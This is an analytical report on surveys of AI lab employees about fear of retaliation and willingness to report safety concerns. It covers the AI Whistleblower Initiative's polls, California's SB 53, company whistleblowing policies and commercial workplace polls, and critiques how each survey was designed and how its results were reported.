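# Surveys of AI lab employees on fear of retaliation and willingness to raise safety concerns

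## What the surveys try to measure, and among whom

A few organisations have polled or interviewed people who work at frontier AI companies about what would happen if they raised a safety concern. Frontier companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the direct evidence comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for their legal protection. Insiders here are current or former employees or contractors of frontier companies.

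Researchers put these questions to insiders because outsiders see so little. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article from December 2025, argued that whistleblowers are probably the only way for the public and regulators to learn whether a company keeps to its voluntary safety standards, and that some dangers could arise while a company is using a model internally, before release. "Only" is a little strong, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a US nonprofit, that outside organisations had tested their models before release. But OpenAI also said that testers need its approval to publish their pre-release findings. If fear keeps insiders quiet, outsiders lose a source of information they cannot easily replace, and they may not notice that they have lost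 it.

### Five things that get merged

Journalists and campaigners often write about "fear of speaking up" as one quantity. It is at least five, and each needs its own question:

- observation: has this person seen something at work that worries them?
- expected retaliation: do they think the employer would harm them for raising it?
- experienced retaliation: has the employer ever done so?
- trust: do they think leaders would act on the concern?
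- stated willingness: do they say they would report it, and to whom?

Mara, an invented employee, tests models for dangerous capabilities. Last spring her team had four days for work that she thought needed three weeks. She told her manager, who shrugged it off, and she faced no retaliation. She doubts that the company would fire her for pressing the point, but expects a less favorable performance review. She likes the chief executive and thinks he would hear her out, but doesn't think he would delay a launch. If a model failed a test outright, she would write to the board anyway, but she would never call a journalist.

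Suppose Mara works at an AI lab and fears retaliation but has never experienced it. A survey that asks about fear will record her concern, but one that asks only about past retaliation will miss it. If a survey asks whether she would report a safety problem, her answer will depend on whether the question mentions the board or the press. Her colleague has no fear of retaliation but would report nothing, because he thinks the leadership made up its mind long ago. Better legal protection might change Mara's behaviour but would not change his.

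Survey answers about retaliation also depend on whether employees speak up. An employer can hardly retaliate against people who have never spoken up, so a company where fear silenced everyone would show almost no retaliation. Studies of known whistleblowers, by contrast, cover only people who spoke up. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), 57–67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and fear of it weighed against reporting in over 40% of cases. We can't work out from these figures how many colleagues saw the same thing and kept quiet.

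### Retaliation, and where a concern can go

Retaliation is harm that an employer does to someone for raising a concern. When the Future of Life Institute questioned companies about their policies in 2025, it listed seven forms: dismissal, demotion or a bad performance review, a cut in pay or benefits, exclusion from meetings or information, harassment, blacklisting within the industry, and legal action. A dismissal or lawsuit is at least visible, even if the two sides dispute the reason for it. But an employee who gets a mediocre review or isn't invited to a meeting may never find out whether it was retaliation, because an innocent explanation is always possible.

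Subtle forms of retaliation can start early. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, described the usual sequence in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. An employee raises a worry, the manager does not share it, the employee goes one level up, and the manager retaliates in the employee's next review. Koch said people in this position frequently don't think of themselves as whistleblowers. The wording of survey questions therefore matters, because such a person could truthfully answer "no" to a question about whistleblowing and "yes" to one about being punished for disagreeing.

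Koch's interviewer, Nathan Labenz, described an experience of his own that is hard to classify. In 2022 he was a volunteer on the "red team" for OpenAI's GPT-4, a group that attacks a model to find its faults before release. The safety measures alarmed him, so he consulted friends in the field and took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI then dropped him from the programme, saying he had talked to outsiders, which was true. Labenz still considers it an open question whether that was retaliation, but a yes-or-no survey question would make him choose.

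Koch sorts reporting by who receives it. Internal reports go to a manager, hotline or board committee within the company. External reports go to a regulator or another public authority, and public reports go to the press or directly to the public. Most people report internally first. Koch recalled figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that over 70% of those who came to it had first raised the matter at work. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI Resource* describes the same order in all six of its named cases, but these cases all became public, so they exclude concerns that companies settled quietly.

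The legal risk grows with each stage of reporting. According to Koch, US law offers almost no protection to someone who goes public, whereas EU law protects public disclosure if the authorities have failed to respond or the person has reason to suspect collusion. Anonymity offers only limited protection. AIWI's collection includes a February 2026 account of OpenAI's security team using a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and email, to identify which employees had seen leaked information that appeared in news stories. "Would you report it?" therefore combines three questions, one for each stage, and an employee could reasonably answer each differently.

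### The people in question

The surveys are mainly about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Including all employees of these companies would make the population too broad, particularly at Google and Meta, where most employees have nothing to do with frontier models. Koch estimated that "a few thousand individuals globally" might see the gravest problems, such as a company losing control of a model. Labenz guessed hundreds or perhaps low thousands. Neither offered a count to support the estimate, so both figures are best read as rough magnitudes that two well-connected people find plausible.

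Beyond that core is a wider group of people who see part of the companies' work, such as outside evaluators, suppliers and the workers who label training data. Koch pointed out that a company that dislikes what evaluators report can refuse them access next time. He also thought it unclear whether evaluators may use the companies' internal channels. No outsider has a list of the people in either group, so no outsider can draw a random sample of them.

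Speaking up is risky for most OpenAI staff partly because they work "at will", as Transformer noted. In US law, this means that their employer can dismiss them at any time without showing cause.

Employees who leave can also lose equity. Much of the pay at these companies comes as shares that vest, or become the employee's own, after a set period, and a person who leaves earlier forfeits them. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months with a public warning about AI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that staff there must stay six months before any stock vests, so he left with none. Vested shares have sometimes been at risk too. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. By AIWI's account, the refusal put about $2 million of vested equity at risk, 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI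 backed down once the press covered the story.

Confidentiality terms are the last of the three. Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a broad nondisclosure agreement can deter an employee even if a court would probably refuse to enforce it, because the employee cannot know that in advance. Trade-secret law adds to the uncertainty. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but exempt internal reports and reports to regulators.

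### Law and company policy in late 2026

California's law matters most, since most of the people building frontier models work there. The state's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report a violation of law, internally or to the government. SB 53, an AI safety act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, adds protections, some of which depend on the employee's role. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects any employee who reports a breach of the act itself, such as a false public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. That danger must also threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1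 billion of damage, in a single incident, and it must arise from expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Mara would probably count as covered. An engineer who trains the same model might not, and a contractor would not, although an earlier draft of the bill included contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

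The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made a report. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), employers must also give staff written notice of their rights every year. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company that meets the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more. As of January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met the definition of a large developer.

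No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover AI workers who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, urged Congress to strengthen them. Koch is the same person mentioned earlier, so the article is advocacy, though well informed. By September, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills containing other binding safeguards, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame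 and colleagues, 2026). The EU is further ahead, at least formally, because its 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. Koch said in 2025 that this protection would extend to the EU's AI Act from August 2026.

Companies' whistleblowing policies have changed faster than the law. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the row over exit agreements, and Anthropic later became the second company to publish one. OpenAI (2026) then revised its policy on 12 January. Campaign material can be out of date. For example, the scorecard on the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies* page still shows OpenAI as the only company with a public policy. The table follows the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026, and the scores are the institute's ratings of policy quality out of ten.

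| Company | Full policy public? | What outsiders can read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Policy on breaches of its safety framework, updated in early 2026 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No | Google's code of conduct, with reporting channels and a no-retaliation clause | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Raising Concerns Policy, revised January 2026 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Partly | Harassment policy and code of conduct; the whistleblower policy itself is not public | 4.7 |
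| xAI | No | A statement that staff may take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies | 1.0 |

Google DeepMind scores almost as well as Anthropic without a public policy because the institute also credited what companies told it in a questionnaire. The ratings assess what a policy promises, but staff may not know that the policy exists. A company's practice can also undercut its policy. The index describes Meta's score as reasonable but undermined by its active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. The institute's idea of good practice for reporting culture includes an anonymised staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Such a survey would measure expected retaliation, the second of Mara's five answers. All of the companies in the index scored zero on tracking how their reporting systems perform, including how many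 people suffer retaliation and how satisfied reporters are.

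## Anonymous polls of frontier lab staff

AIWI has run two anonymous polls of frontier lab staff. It was collecting answers to the first by June 2025, when it was still called OAISIS. It had opened the second, developed with Coventry University in England, by June 2026. It does not appear to have published a full report on either. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from about ten minutes of Koch's August 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, which took place while the first poll was still open. Koch hedged several of the figures with "I think" or "I believe". The interview was also a friendly one, since the host, Labenz, had donated to AIWI, helped it raise money and signed its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

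### How the first poll worked

AIWI created a separate survey link for each company and shared the links through its network, sending some directly to people. It collected no names or contact details. It later added an open call, and the podcast episode's notes included a link so that any insider listening could take part.

A separate link for each company lets a pollster sort answers by company without asking people where they work. The links are weak evidence that a respondent works there, however, because recipients can forward them. Labenz asked how AIWI made sure it was hearing from the right people, and remarked that few of them would want to confirm a work email address before answering questions about whistleblowing. Koch described the links and the anonymity in reply, but no identity check. Where people sent a link to acquaintances, the personal connection offers some assurance.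 Koch mentioned no such safeguard for the open call.

The open call may also have biased later answers. In a single episode, Koch reported interim results, argued for publishing policies and invited insiders to take the poll. Anyone who came to the poll that way might already have heard that every respondent so far wanted the policies published. AIWI could address this by separating answers received before the broadcast from those received afterwards, but there is no public sign that it has.

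### What Koch reported

Koch's main results were these:

| Subject | Koch's figure | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Judging risks | Roughly half had low confidence in their own ability to assess them | The answer scale, and where "low" begins on it |
| Government | 100% were "not very" or "not at all" confident that it would understand or act on a report | Which government or agency people had in mind |
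| Outside help | Over 90% knew of no organisation that supports whistleblowers | Whether they had to recall a name or recognise one |
| Company policy | 55% did not know that their company's stated policy existed, or did not know where to find it | How many fell into each group |
| Training | The "vast majority" had received none | The percentage |
| Publishing policies | 100% were in favour | Whether the question mentioned any drawback |

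Koch gave no percentage for how many respondents expected retaliation, had suffered it or would report a concern. When Labenz pressed him on what insiders had experienced, Koch said there was "very little data" and referred to public cases and to what whistleblower support groups see. From what AIWI has made public, the poll is mainly evidence about what staff know and whether they trust the authorities.

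Its advocates have sometimes used it to claim more than that. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper that Koch co-wrote, states in its summary that "anonymous surveys indicate that employees are afraid of retaliation". The main text more carefully states that employees are unaware of reporting channels or fear retaliation if they use them. The paper gives no numbers that would separate employees who don't know about the channels from those who are afraid to use them.

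Labenz also overstated the 55% figure when introducing the episode, saying that most frontier lab insiders "don't even know if their companies have internal whistleblowing policies". Koch's figure also included people who knew about a policy but couldn't find it, and it described only those who had answered. The finding is still plausible, but the absence of policies can't explain it, since OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral had all publicly said that they had one, according to the scorecard on the AI Whistleblower Initiative's campaign page.

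Fear may cause some of that ignorance. By AIWI's account, one respondent was poorly informed about the company's procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". The campaign page also mentions a former insider who said managers would automatically learn which employees had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If Mara believed that about her own company, she might skip the training to avoid her manager's attention, and a pollster would count her as uninformed.

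Respondents' unanimous distrust of government seems to be more about competence than hostility. Koch asked listeners to imagine a researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, who has found something she does not understand and must explain it to a state attorney general. He paraphrased one respondent as saying they would not try to contact the government without knowing the right person or agency. Respondents strongly supported a single dedicated channel for such reports. AIWI was lobbying the EU for one at the time, and in late November 2025 the EU opened an anonymous tool for reporting breaches of its AI Act, according to Coventry University's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026). Insiders might answer differently now, at least in Europe. The strength of the unanimous result also depends on how many people responded.

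Over 90% of respondents knew of no whistleblower support organisation, which is odd because AIWI is one and recruited through its own network. Perhaps the question excluded AIWI, or the invitations did not make clear what it does. The result counts a little against the suspicion that AIWI polled only its own followers, since committed followers would presumably have known of at least one such group. It is also convenient for AIWI, which offers this kind of help and needs donors.

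The unanimous support for publishing policies deserves the least weight. Respondents lose nothing by agreeing, and few employees have any reason to want their company to hide its complaints procedure. Agreement is also unsurprising among people who answered a campaigner's poll.

### No sample size and no full report

In June 2025 Wilson and colleagues promised that OAISIS would release "further quantitative and qualitative analysis" of the full results "in the coming months". Eighteen months later, that analysis, the number of respondents, the list of questions and the poll's opening and closing dates all still seem to be unpublished. Even the percentages rarely appear in writing. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative launched its campaign on 30 July 2025, about a week before the interview, it wrote only that "many" AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' internal systems.

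Koch's percentages suggest a sample of at least 11 people, assuming he rounded to the nearest whole number and everyone answered every question. No count out of ten or fewer respondents rounds to 55%, but six out of 11 does. Ten out of 11 is 91%, which fits "over 90%", and five or six out of 11 is roughly half. A poll of 11 people could therefore have produced all of his figures, but so could a poll of 200. If the poll covered even four companies, 11 respondents would average fewer than three per company.

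A senior member of a safety team told AIWI that the difficulty of judging a risk's severity was an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while more junior staff frequently rated it lower. Koch suggested that this was because junior staff work on concrete problems, while senior staff have to decide what the problems are. He added that the pattern might just reflect a "limited sample size", his only hint about how large the sample was. The same caution applies to the percentages, which he gave without it.

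AIWI may have good reasons for withholding detail. If only two people from one company answered, and one had a senior safety job, a table of results by company and seniority could identify that person to colleagues. But publishing a bare total or the questionnaire would identify nobody. Without the questionnaire, outsiders can't tell whether the wording steered people towards an answer, and other researchers can't repeat the questions later to see whether anything has changed. Koch also chose which results to mention on air. A full report would include the ones he left out, some of which might reassure the companies.

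The answers are also getting old. Since Koch reported them, Anthropic has published its policy, and California has begun requiring frontier developers to give employees clear notice of their whistleblower rights. The share of staff who can't find a policy may well have fallen, so even a flawless survey from mid-2025 would now need repeating.

### The quotations

In AIWI's most repeated quotation, an insider predicts that reporting through official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Mara similarly expects a worse review but not dismissal. The quotation is evidence of fear, as advocates say, but the insider apparently did not expect to lose their job. Koch agreed that subtle retaliation is likely but thought that there was probably still a lot of overt retaliation.

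The sentence's history is harder to establish. Wilson and colleagues print it in quotation marks, credit it to an "AI employee" and cite the forthcoming survey. AIWI also credits it to the survey on its campaign page, but elsewhere has presented the same words as something an insider told it in interviews and conversations. Koch introduced the sentence on the podcast as "rephrased", a warning that the printed versions lack. In print, using the channels "would likely result" in subtle consequences, but Koch left out "likely".

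The confusion between survey answers and interviews could be innocent. AIWI may have asked some people its survey questions in conversation, or someone may have described a written answer loosely. Koch himself did not separate the two when he said that the finding about unknown policies came from "a lot of conversations" and also from the survey. But if the same insiders answered the poll and gave interviews, the two are not fully independent evidence, and agreement between them is weaker confirmation.

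Rephrasing is a reasonable way to protect respondents, since colleagues can recognise each other's writing, though Koch did not explain on air why AIWI did it. It also means that readers can rely on the gist of a quotation but not its wording. For example, the contrast between "subtle" and "overt" could be the respondent's or an editor's.

In the policy paper, an AI employee thinks that for urgent and significant concerns, anonymous disclosure to journalists "might be the most effective approach", but would prefer more structured channels if they existed. On the podcast, Koch described survey respondents who felt that "the only thing I can do" about something important is go straight to a journalist. He may have had a different person in mind, but if he was recalling the same answer, he turned a tentative view about what works best into a claim that nothing else is possible. The difference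 matters because someone with the tentative view might still use a good internal hotline.

The third quotation in the paper is about government. This respondent "had no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms" and believed that using them would have breached confidentiality agreements with the company. The past tense suggests that the respondent was a former employee, which would mean that the first poll was not confined to current staff. The belief may have been at least partly wrong, because according to the paper, an SEC rule forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. A clear letter from a lawyer or regulator might do more than a new law to help someone who stays silent because of a contract they may have misread.

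The paper prints three quotations, and neither it nor the podcast gives the number of people who wrote something similar or the opposite. The quotations show that some insiders hold these views, but not how common the views are. The paper's authors were urging Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so they had good reason to pick the most striking quotations.

### The 2026 poll with Coventry University

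The second poll's design is better documented than the first's. According to AIWI, any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. The questions cover what kinds of concerns people could raise, what stops them, how they evaluate a concern and which channels they would use. The poll has a five-minute core part and a ten-minute extended part. Both are optional, as is every question, including the one about where the respondent works. People who would rather talk can book an interview over an encrypted service and may use an email alias.

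The eligibility list leaves out contractors and former employees, although both can be insiders and one of the 2025 quotations seems to come from someone who had left. It also includes any Meta employee, whatever they work on. If AIWI publishes results, a change since 2025 could reflect this different mix of people as easily as a change inside the companies.

Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions, which is an improvement on a poll with no known outside review. But ethics boards mainly protect participants, and their approval does not make a sample representative. Coventry is also not a sceptical partner. Dimitrios Kafteranis, a law scholar there, signed AIWI's 2025 campaign. He and a colleague, Adam Fenton, lead a doctoral project on AI whistleblowers, and the university's article about it argues for safer reporting channels and financial rewards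 for people who use them. AIWI's survey page does not name the academics who worked on the questions, so it is unclear whether Kafteranis was one of them. Shared sympathies don't make a questionnaire biased, but a partner from outside the campaign would have been better placed to notice any bias.

AIWI also describes four checks to address the problem Labenz raised of confirming that anonymous respondents are who they say they are. The way it recruits people gives a first indication of where they work. It monitors how they move through the survey for inconsistent patterns, and it includes "trivial" questions that only someone inside these companies could answer. After collecting the data, it will scan for contradictory answers and remove those that suggest bad faith.

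Each check has a drawback. A cautious employee may see a trivial question about internal structure as a trap, or feel that answering it would be a small breach of confidentiality. If every question really is optional, an impostor can skip the difficult ones. AIWI could discard responses from people who do so, but it would also lose some cautious employees. The final clean-up also requires judgement. A future report would be more convincing if AIWI stated how many responses it had removed and by what rule, and if it had fixed the rule before looking at the answers.

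The checks also conflict with the privacy promises. Near the top of the page, AIWI promises "no IP tracking, no cookies, no metadata collection". Metadata here means information about the response other than the answers, such as how long someone took. Further down, under the checks on identity, AIWI writes, "We monitor metadata on survey completion and inconsistent navigation patterns". As written, the first promise covers all metadata, though AIWI may have meant only metadata that could identify a person, which completion times need not do. AIWI also assures readers that "no data is being recorded", which can't be literally true of a survey.

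The contradiction may just be careless drafting, but it is still unfortunate. AIWI is polling people who understand data collection unusually well, and some of them work for a company whose security team reportedly searched staff messages for the source of leaks. The most frightened will probably read the small print most closely. If the contradiction puts them off, AIWI will lose the people whose answers matter most to a poll about fear, and it will not be able to tell how many.

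AIWI promises a report on this poll as well, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In the meantime, AIWI published its collection of whistleblower cases in the spring.

### An advocate with access

AIWI openly supports stronger protection for whistleblowers. Koch helped write the 2025 policy paper and the August 2026 appeal to Congress by Sayidali and colleagues. In an October article for Fortune, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), he and two co-authors accused OpenAI of policing its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. AIWI asks OpenAI employees, among others, to fill in its survey, and the survey page advertises AIWI's work against "preemption", a federal override of state AI laws.

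Employees who think this criticism is unfair will probably ignore an invitation from AIWI, which would make the results look worse than the truth. Employees who are afraid of being linked to a known critic of the company may also ignore it, which would make the results look better than the truth. There is no good way to tell from the answers which effect is larger.

However, AIWI can reach people whom ordinary pollsters can't. In December 2024 it launched Third Opinion, which OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) describes as a confidential platform for expert guidance. An insider sends a question without confidential details, AIWI helps refine it and finds independent experts, and the insider gets answers without revealing their name or employer. AIWI developed the service with a former OpenAI whistleblower. AIWI's host organisation,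 Whistleblower-Netzwerk, is Germany's oldest whistleblowing nonprofit. Staff who would delete an email from a polling firm might answer a group like this, particularly if a friend forwarded the link. AIWI's access to these staff can't be separated from its campaigning, because both come from the same source.

To reduce bias in the answers, AIWI promises not to use the 2026 survey to compare or rank companies, and tells respondents that making their employer look better or worse will therefore neither help nor hurt it. This gives loyal employees less reason to flatter the company and angry ones less reason to punish it. But it also means that someone weighing an offer from a rival lab cannot learn from AIWI where people are less afraid. Koch noticed some differences between companies in the first poll but did not say which company did better.

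The promise may not reassure every employee. AIWI's campaign page already compares companies in a scorecard, although only on how transparent they are about their policies. OAISIS's *INSIDE AI #16*, a newsletter from July 2025, announced that the group had contributed research to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company whistleblowing systems. Neither fact breaks the promise, which covers only what AIWI does with survey answers, but a wary employee might not make that distinction.

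Koch told Transformer in late 2025 that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for details of whistleblowing systems. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately. He said AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the campaign began, and remained comfortable with its own legal position.

Koch's account is the only public one, and the letter itself is not available. It isn't clear whether the poll was connected to the letter. Koch tied the letter to the campaign, whereas Transformer wrote that AIWI had also been asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels. If Koch's account is right, one company chose to send a lawyer's letter rather than discuss publishing its policy. That is some evidence about its management, but it doesn't show how many of its staff are afraid.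 The letter might still affect the next poll, since employees may be less willing to answer if they hear that their company has threatened the pollster.

The companies could sample their staff better themselves because they have complete staff lists. They could invite everyone or draw a random sample, and they would know how many people declined. But employees might hesitate to say in a company survey that they are afraid of their employer. An outside researcher could avoid that problem by working from the company's staff list and guaranteeing that managers would never see individual answers, though only if the company agreed.

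## Commercial polls of people who build or use AI at work

Frontier lab staff are difficult to reach, so commercial pollsters have questioned much broader groups. None of these polls seems to have sampled frontier companies specifically, and one left out technical staff altogether. Readers who see a headline that 82% of "AI workers" keep quiet about safety may well assume it refers to people at OpenAI or Anthropic.

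### The Movchan survey

Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported for the technology news site Tech.co on a survey by the firm Movchan Agency. In the survey, 82% of the AI workers who answered said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting. The survey also found that 72% would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability work.

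It is unclear how many people answered, how Movchan recruited them, where they worked or what made someone an "AI worker". The label could cover a researcher who trains frontier models or a programmer who adds a chatbot to a shopping site. As with AIWI's first poll, the percentages could come from a small sample or a large one. Mousicos links to the agency's own write-up, which may give these details and is worth checking before relying on the figure.

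The wording is a problem at any sample size. One question covers three kinds of concern, so a respondent would answer yes after keeping quiet about a safety risk, a disappointing product or a wrong number on a slide. If 82% answer yes, the share who kept quiet about safety could be anything from zero to 82%.

Mara, the invented tester, would have to answer yes if she had once let an exaggerated accuracy figure pass because the presenter's boss was in the room. She would then count as silent in the survey, even though she had taken her biggest worry, the rushed safety tests, to her manager.

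As Mousicos describes it, the question also has no time limit, so someone with ten years of meetings has had many more chances to keep quiet than a recent hire. A person who says nothing in a meeting may also raise the concern with the team leader by email afterward. The article's headline, "82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety", leaves out accuracy and capability and implies a habit, though respondents may have kept quiet only once.

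Movchan's question also assumes that people who keep quiet do so out of fear. Some keep quiet because they aren't sure of their facts, which is probably common, given that roughly half of the respondents to AIWI's first poll had low confidence in their own ability to assess risks. They can't answer the question accurately, because "no" would suggest that they had spoken up or had never had a concern, and "yes" would suggest that they were afraid.

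The follow-up figures are hard to interpret because it is unclear who the percentages refer to. If the 54% is a share of all respondents, as Mousicos' phrasing suggests, about two-thirds of those who had kept quiet did so repeatedly. Presumably only people who had kept quiet gave reasons. If so, about 34% of the whole sample feared blacklisting and 33% feared losing equity. These could largely be the same people if Movchan let them choose several reasons.

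Those two reasons, blacklisting and the loss of unvested equity, are still the most useful part of the survey. Both are on the Future of Life Institute's list of forms of retaliation, at least if losing equity counts as a cut in pay or benefits, and neither is simply a fear of dismissal. Blacklisting would also affect someone's future employment. Unvested equity is a familiar worry at frontier labs, but start-ups of every kind pay people partly in shares, so this answer doesn't show where a respondent works.

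Nearly one in four respondents also said that their company overstated what its AI could do. If the same people answered both questions, at least 57% of the sample had kept quiet about something but did not say that their company overstated its AI's abilities. So most of the silence was probably not about exaggerated marketing. It could have been about safety, or about small errors that were quickly fixed.

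The 72% support for a pause doesn't measure fear, because an employee can want a pause and feel free to say so at work. "Memorandum" may also be a slip for "moratorium", and people might have answered differently if Movchan had asked them to sign something. The figure may also partly reflect who took part. If people worried about AI were more likely to answer, the survey would overstate support for a pause and perhaps also how common it is to stay silent.

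Many respondents said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position, and Mousicos concludes that business leaders should foster transparency to keep talented staff. It is not clear what Movchan sells, but if it advises AI companies on their public image, it had an interest in this result because it could use the finding in a sales pitch.

The survey therefore can't be used to estimate percentages for frontier labs. If the respondents are genuine, it shows that some people in the AI industry remember holding back because they feared being blacklisted or losing equity. Researchers with access to lab staff could ask about both fears, with separate questions for safety, capability and accuracy.

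### The gap between executives and employees

*Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, an article on the British human-resources news site HRreview, reports that three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation. However, 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. The AI here is the software that people use in their jobs. For example, a recruiter might notice that a screening tool keeps rejecting older applicants.

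WRITER, a San Francisco company that sells AI agents and the controls for supervising them to large businesses, sponsored the survey. According to its press release (WRITER, 2026), it worked with the research firm Workplace Intelligence to survey 1,200 top executives and 1,200 employees between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. Employees had to be using generative AI at work, and executives had to work for a company that allowed it. The companies had from 100 to over 10,000 staff and came from nearly 30 industries. WRITER didn't explain in the release how the two firms found the respondents.

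Hardly anyone in this sample could have seen a dangerous model before its release. WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) lists respondents in almost equal numbers from human resources, finance, legal, marketing, sales and "CS", which presumably means customer service or customer success. It has no engineering category, and WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) describes the employees as "non-technical". Frontier labs also employ lawyers and recruiters, so a few lab employees could have taken part, but nobody could identify their answers.

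HRreview wrongly reported that all 2,400 respondents were in the UK. WRITER's press release lists the US, the UK, Ireland, the Benelux countries, France and Germany, while the report's web page lists Australia instead of Ireland and the Benelux countries. HRreview's mistake matters a little more than usual because neither the press release nor WRITER's longer summary includes the three-in-ten and 90% figures that HRreview reported. HRreview also paraphrased the survey questions, and their exact wording could change what the answers mean.

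The two results are compatible even as HRreview reports them. If three in ten employees feel unsafe, up to seven in ten feel safe. If 70% of staff felt safe at every company in the survey, every executive could reasonably agree that "employees are comfortable raising concerns" without being wrong about their staff. To measure a misperception, WRITER would have had to ask executives what share of employees felt unsafe and compare their estimates with the employees' answers.

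The questions also seem to differ in seriousness. "Raising concerns about AI" could include telling a manager that the new software is slow. "Reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour" sounds more like an accusation, particularly if the manager chose the tool, so an employee could be comfortable doing the first but afraid to do the second.

WRITER also does not appear to have matched executives with employees at the same companies, so the most confident executives might run the companies where people do feel safe. Half of those counted as employees were managers, who may feel safer than the people they manage. If so, the three-in-ten figure understates fear among ordinary staff, though WRITER would need to publish separate results for the two groups to show that.

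Some of the difference could come from executives' general tendency to give rosier answers. In an earlier survey of 1,600 Americans, WRITER found that 75% of executives but only 45% of employees thought their company had adopted AI very successfully. In the 2026 survey, however, three-quarters of executives said their AI strategy was "more for show" than for guidance, and 54% said AI was tearing their company apart. These executives were not simply defending their companies, which makes their confidence about staff a bit more interesting.

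They may also have tended to agree with whatever the survey stated, which researchers call acquiescence. In WRITER's results, 97% of executives said AI had been beneficial and 48% called its adoption at their company a massive disappointment, so at least 45% must have said both. Both can be true, since a useful tool can still fall short of what the company hoped for. But acquiescence would inflate the 90%, and could inflate the three in ten if WRITER asked employees to agree that they felt unsafe.

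The employee figure measures only expected retaliation. HRreview separately reports that 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce output that was dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. These might be mostly the same people who felt unsafe, or mostly different ones. This matters to an employer because frightened employees who have seen a problem are already withholding information, while those who haven't seen one may do so later.

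These employees could plausibly fear being seen as unwilling to use AI, a fear that has little to do with secrecy. According to WRITER, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who couldn't or wouldn't use AI, and 77% said people who refused to become proficient would not be considered for promotion. HRreview reported the survey's warning that staff might keep quiet to avoid looking resistant to innovation. The recruiter with the faulty screening tool might have this worry. A researcher at an AI lab could also get a reputation for slowing things down, but few colleagues would suspect them of not wanting to use AI.

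WRITER had commercial reasons to publish alarming results. Its summary describes companies' poor control over AI, then claims that WRITER was built to meet that need. Workplace Intelligence, the research firm that WRITER calls independent, says it helps companies and executives tell their "workplace story". Its *Case Study* of the project includes a testimonial praising its ability to "plug into the zeitgeist". None of this means that anyone made up the numbers, but a sponsor looking for publicity has a reason to ask questions that yield dramatic answers. WRITER also uses dramatic labels. It reported that 29% of employees had "sabotaged" their company's AI strategy, a category that includes using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI.

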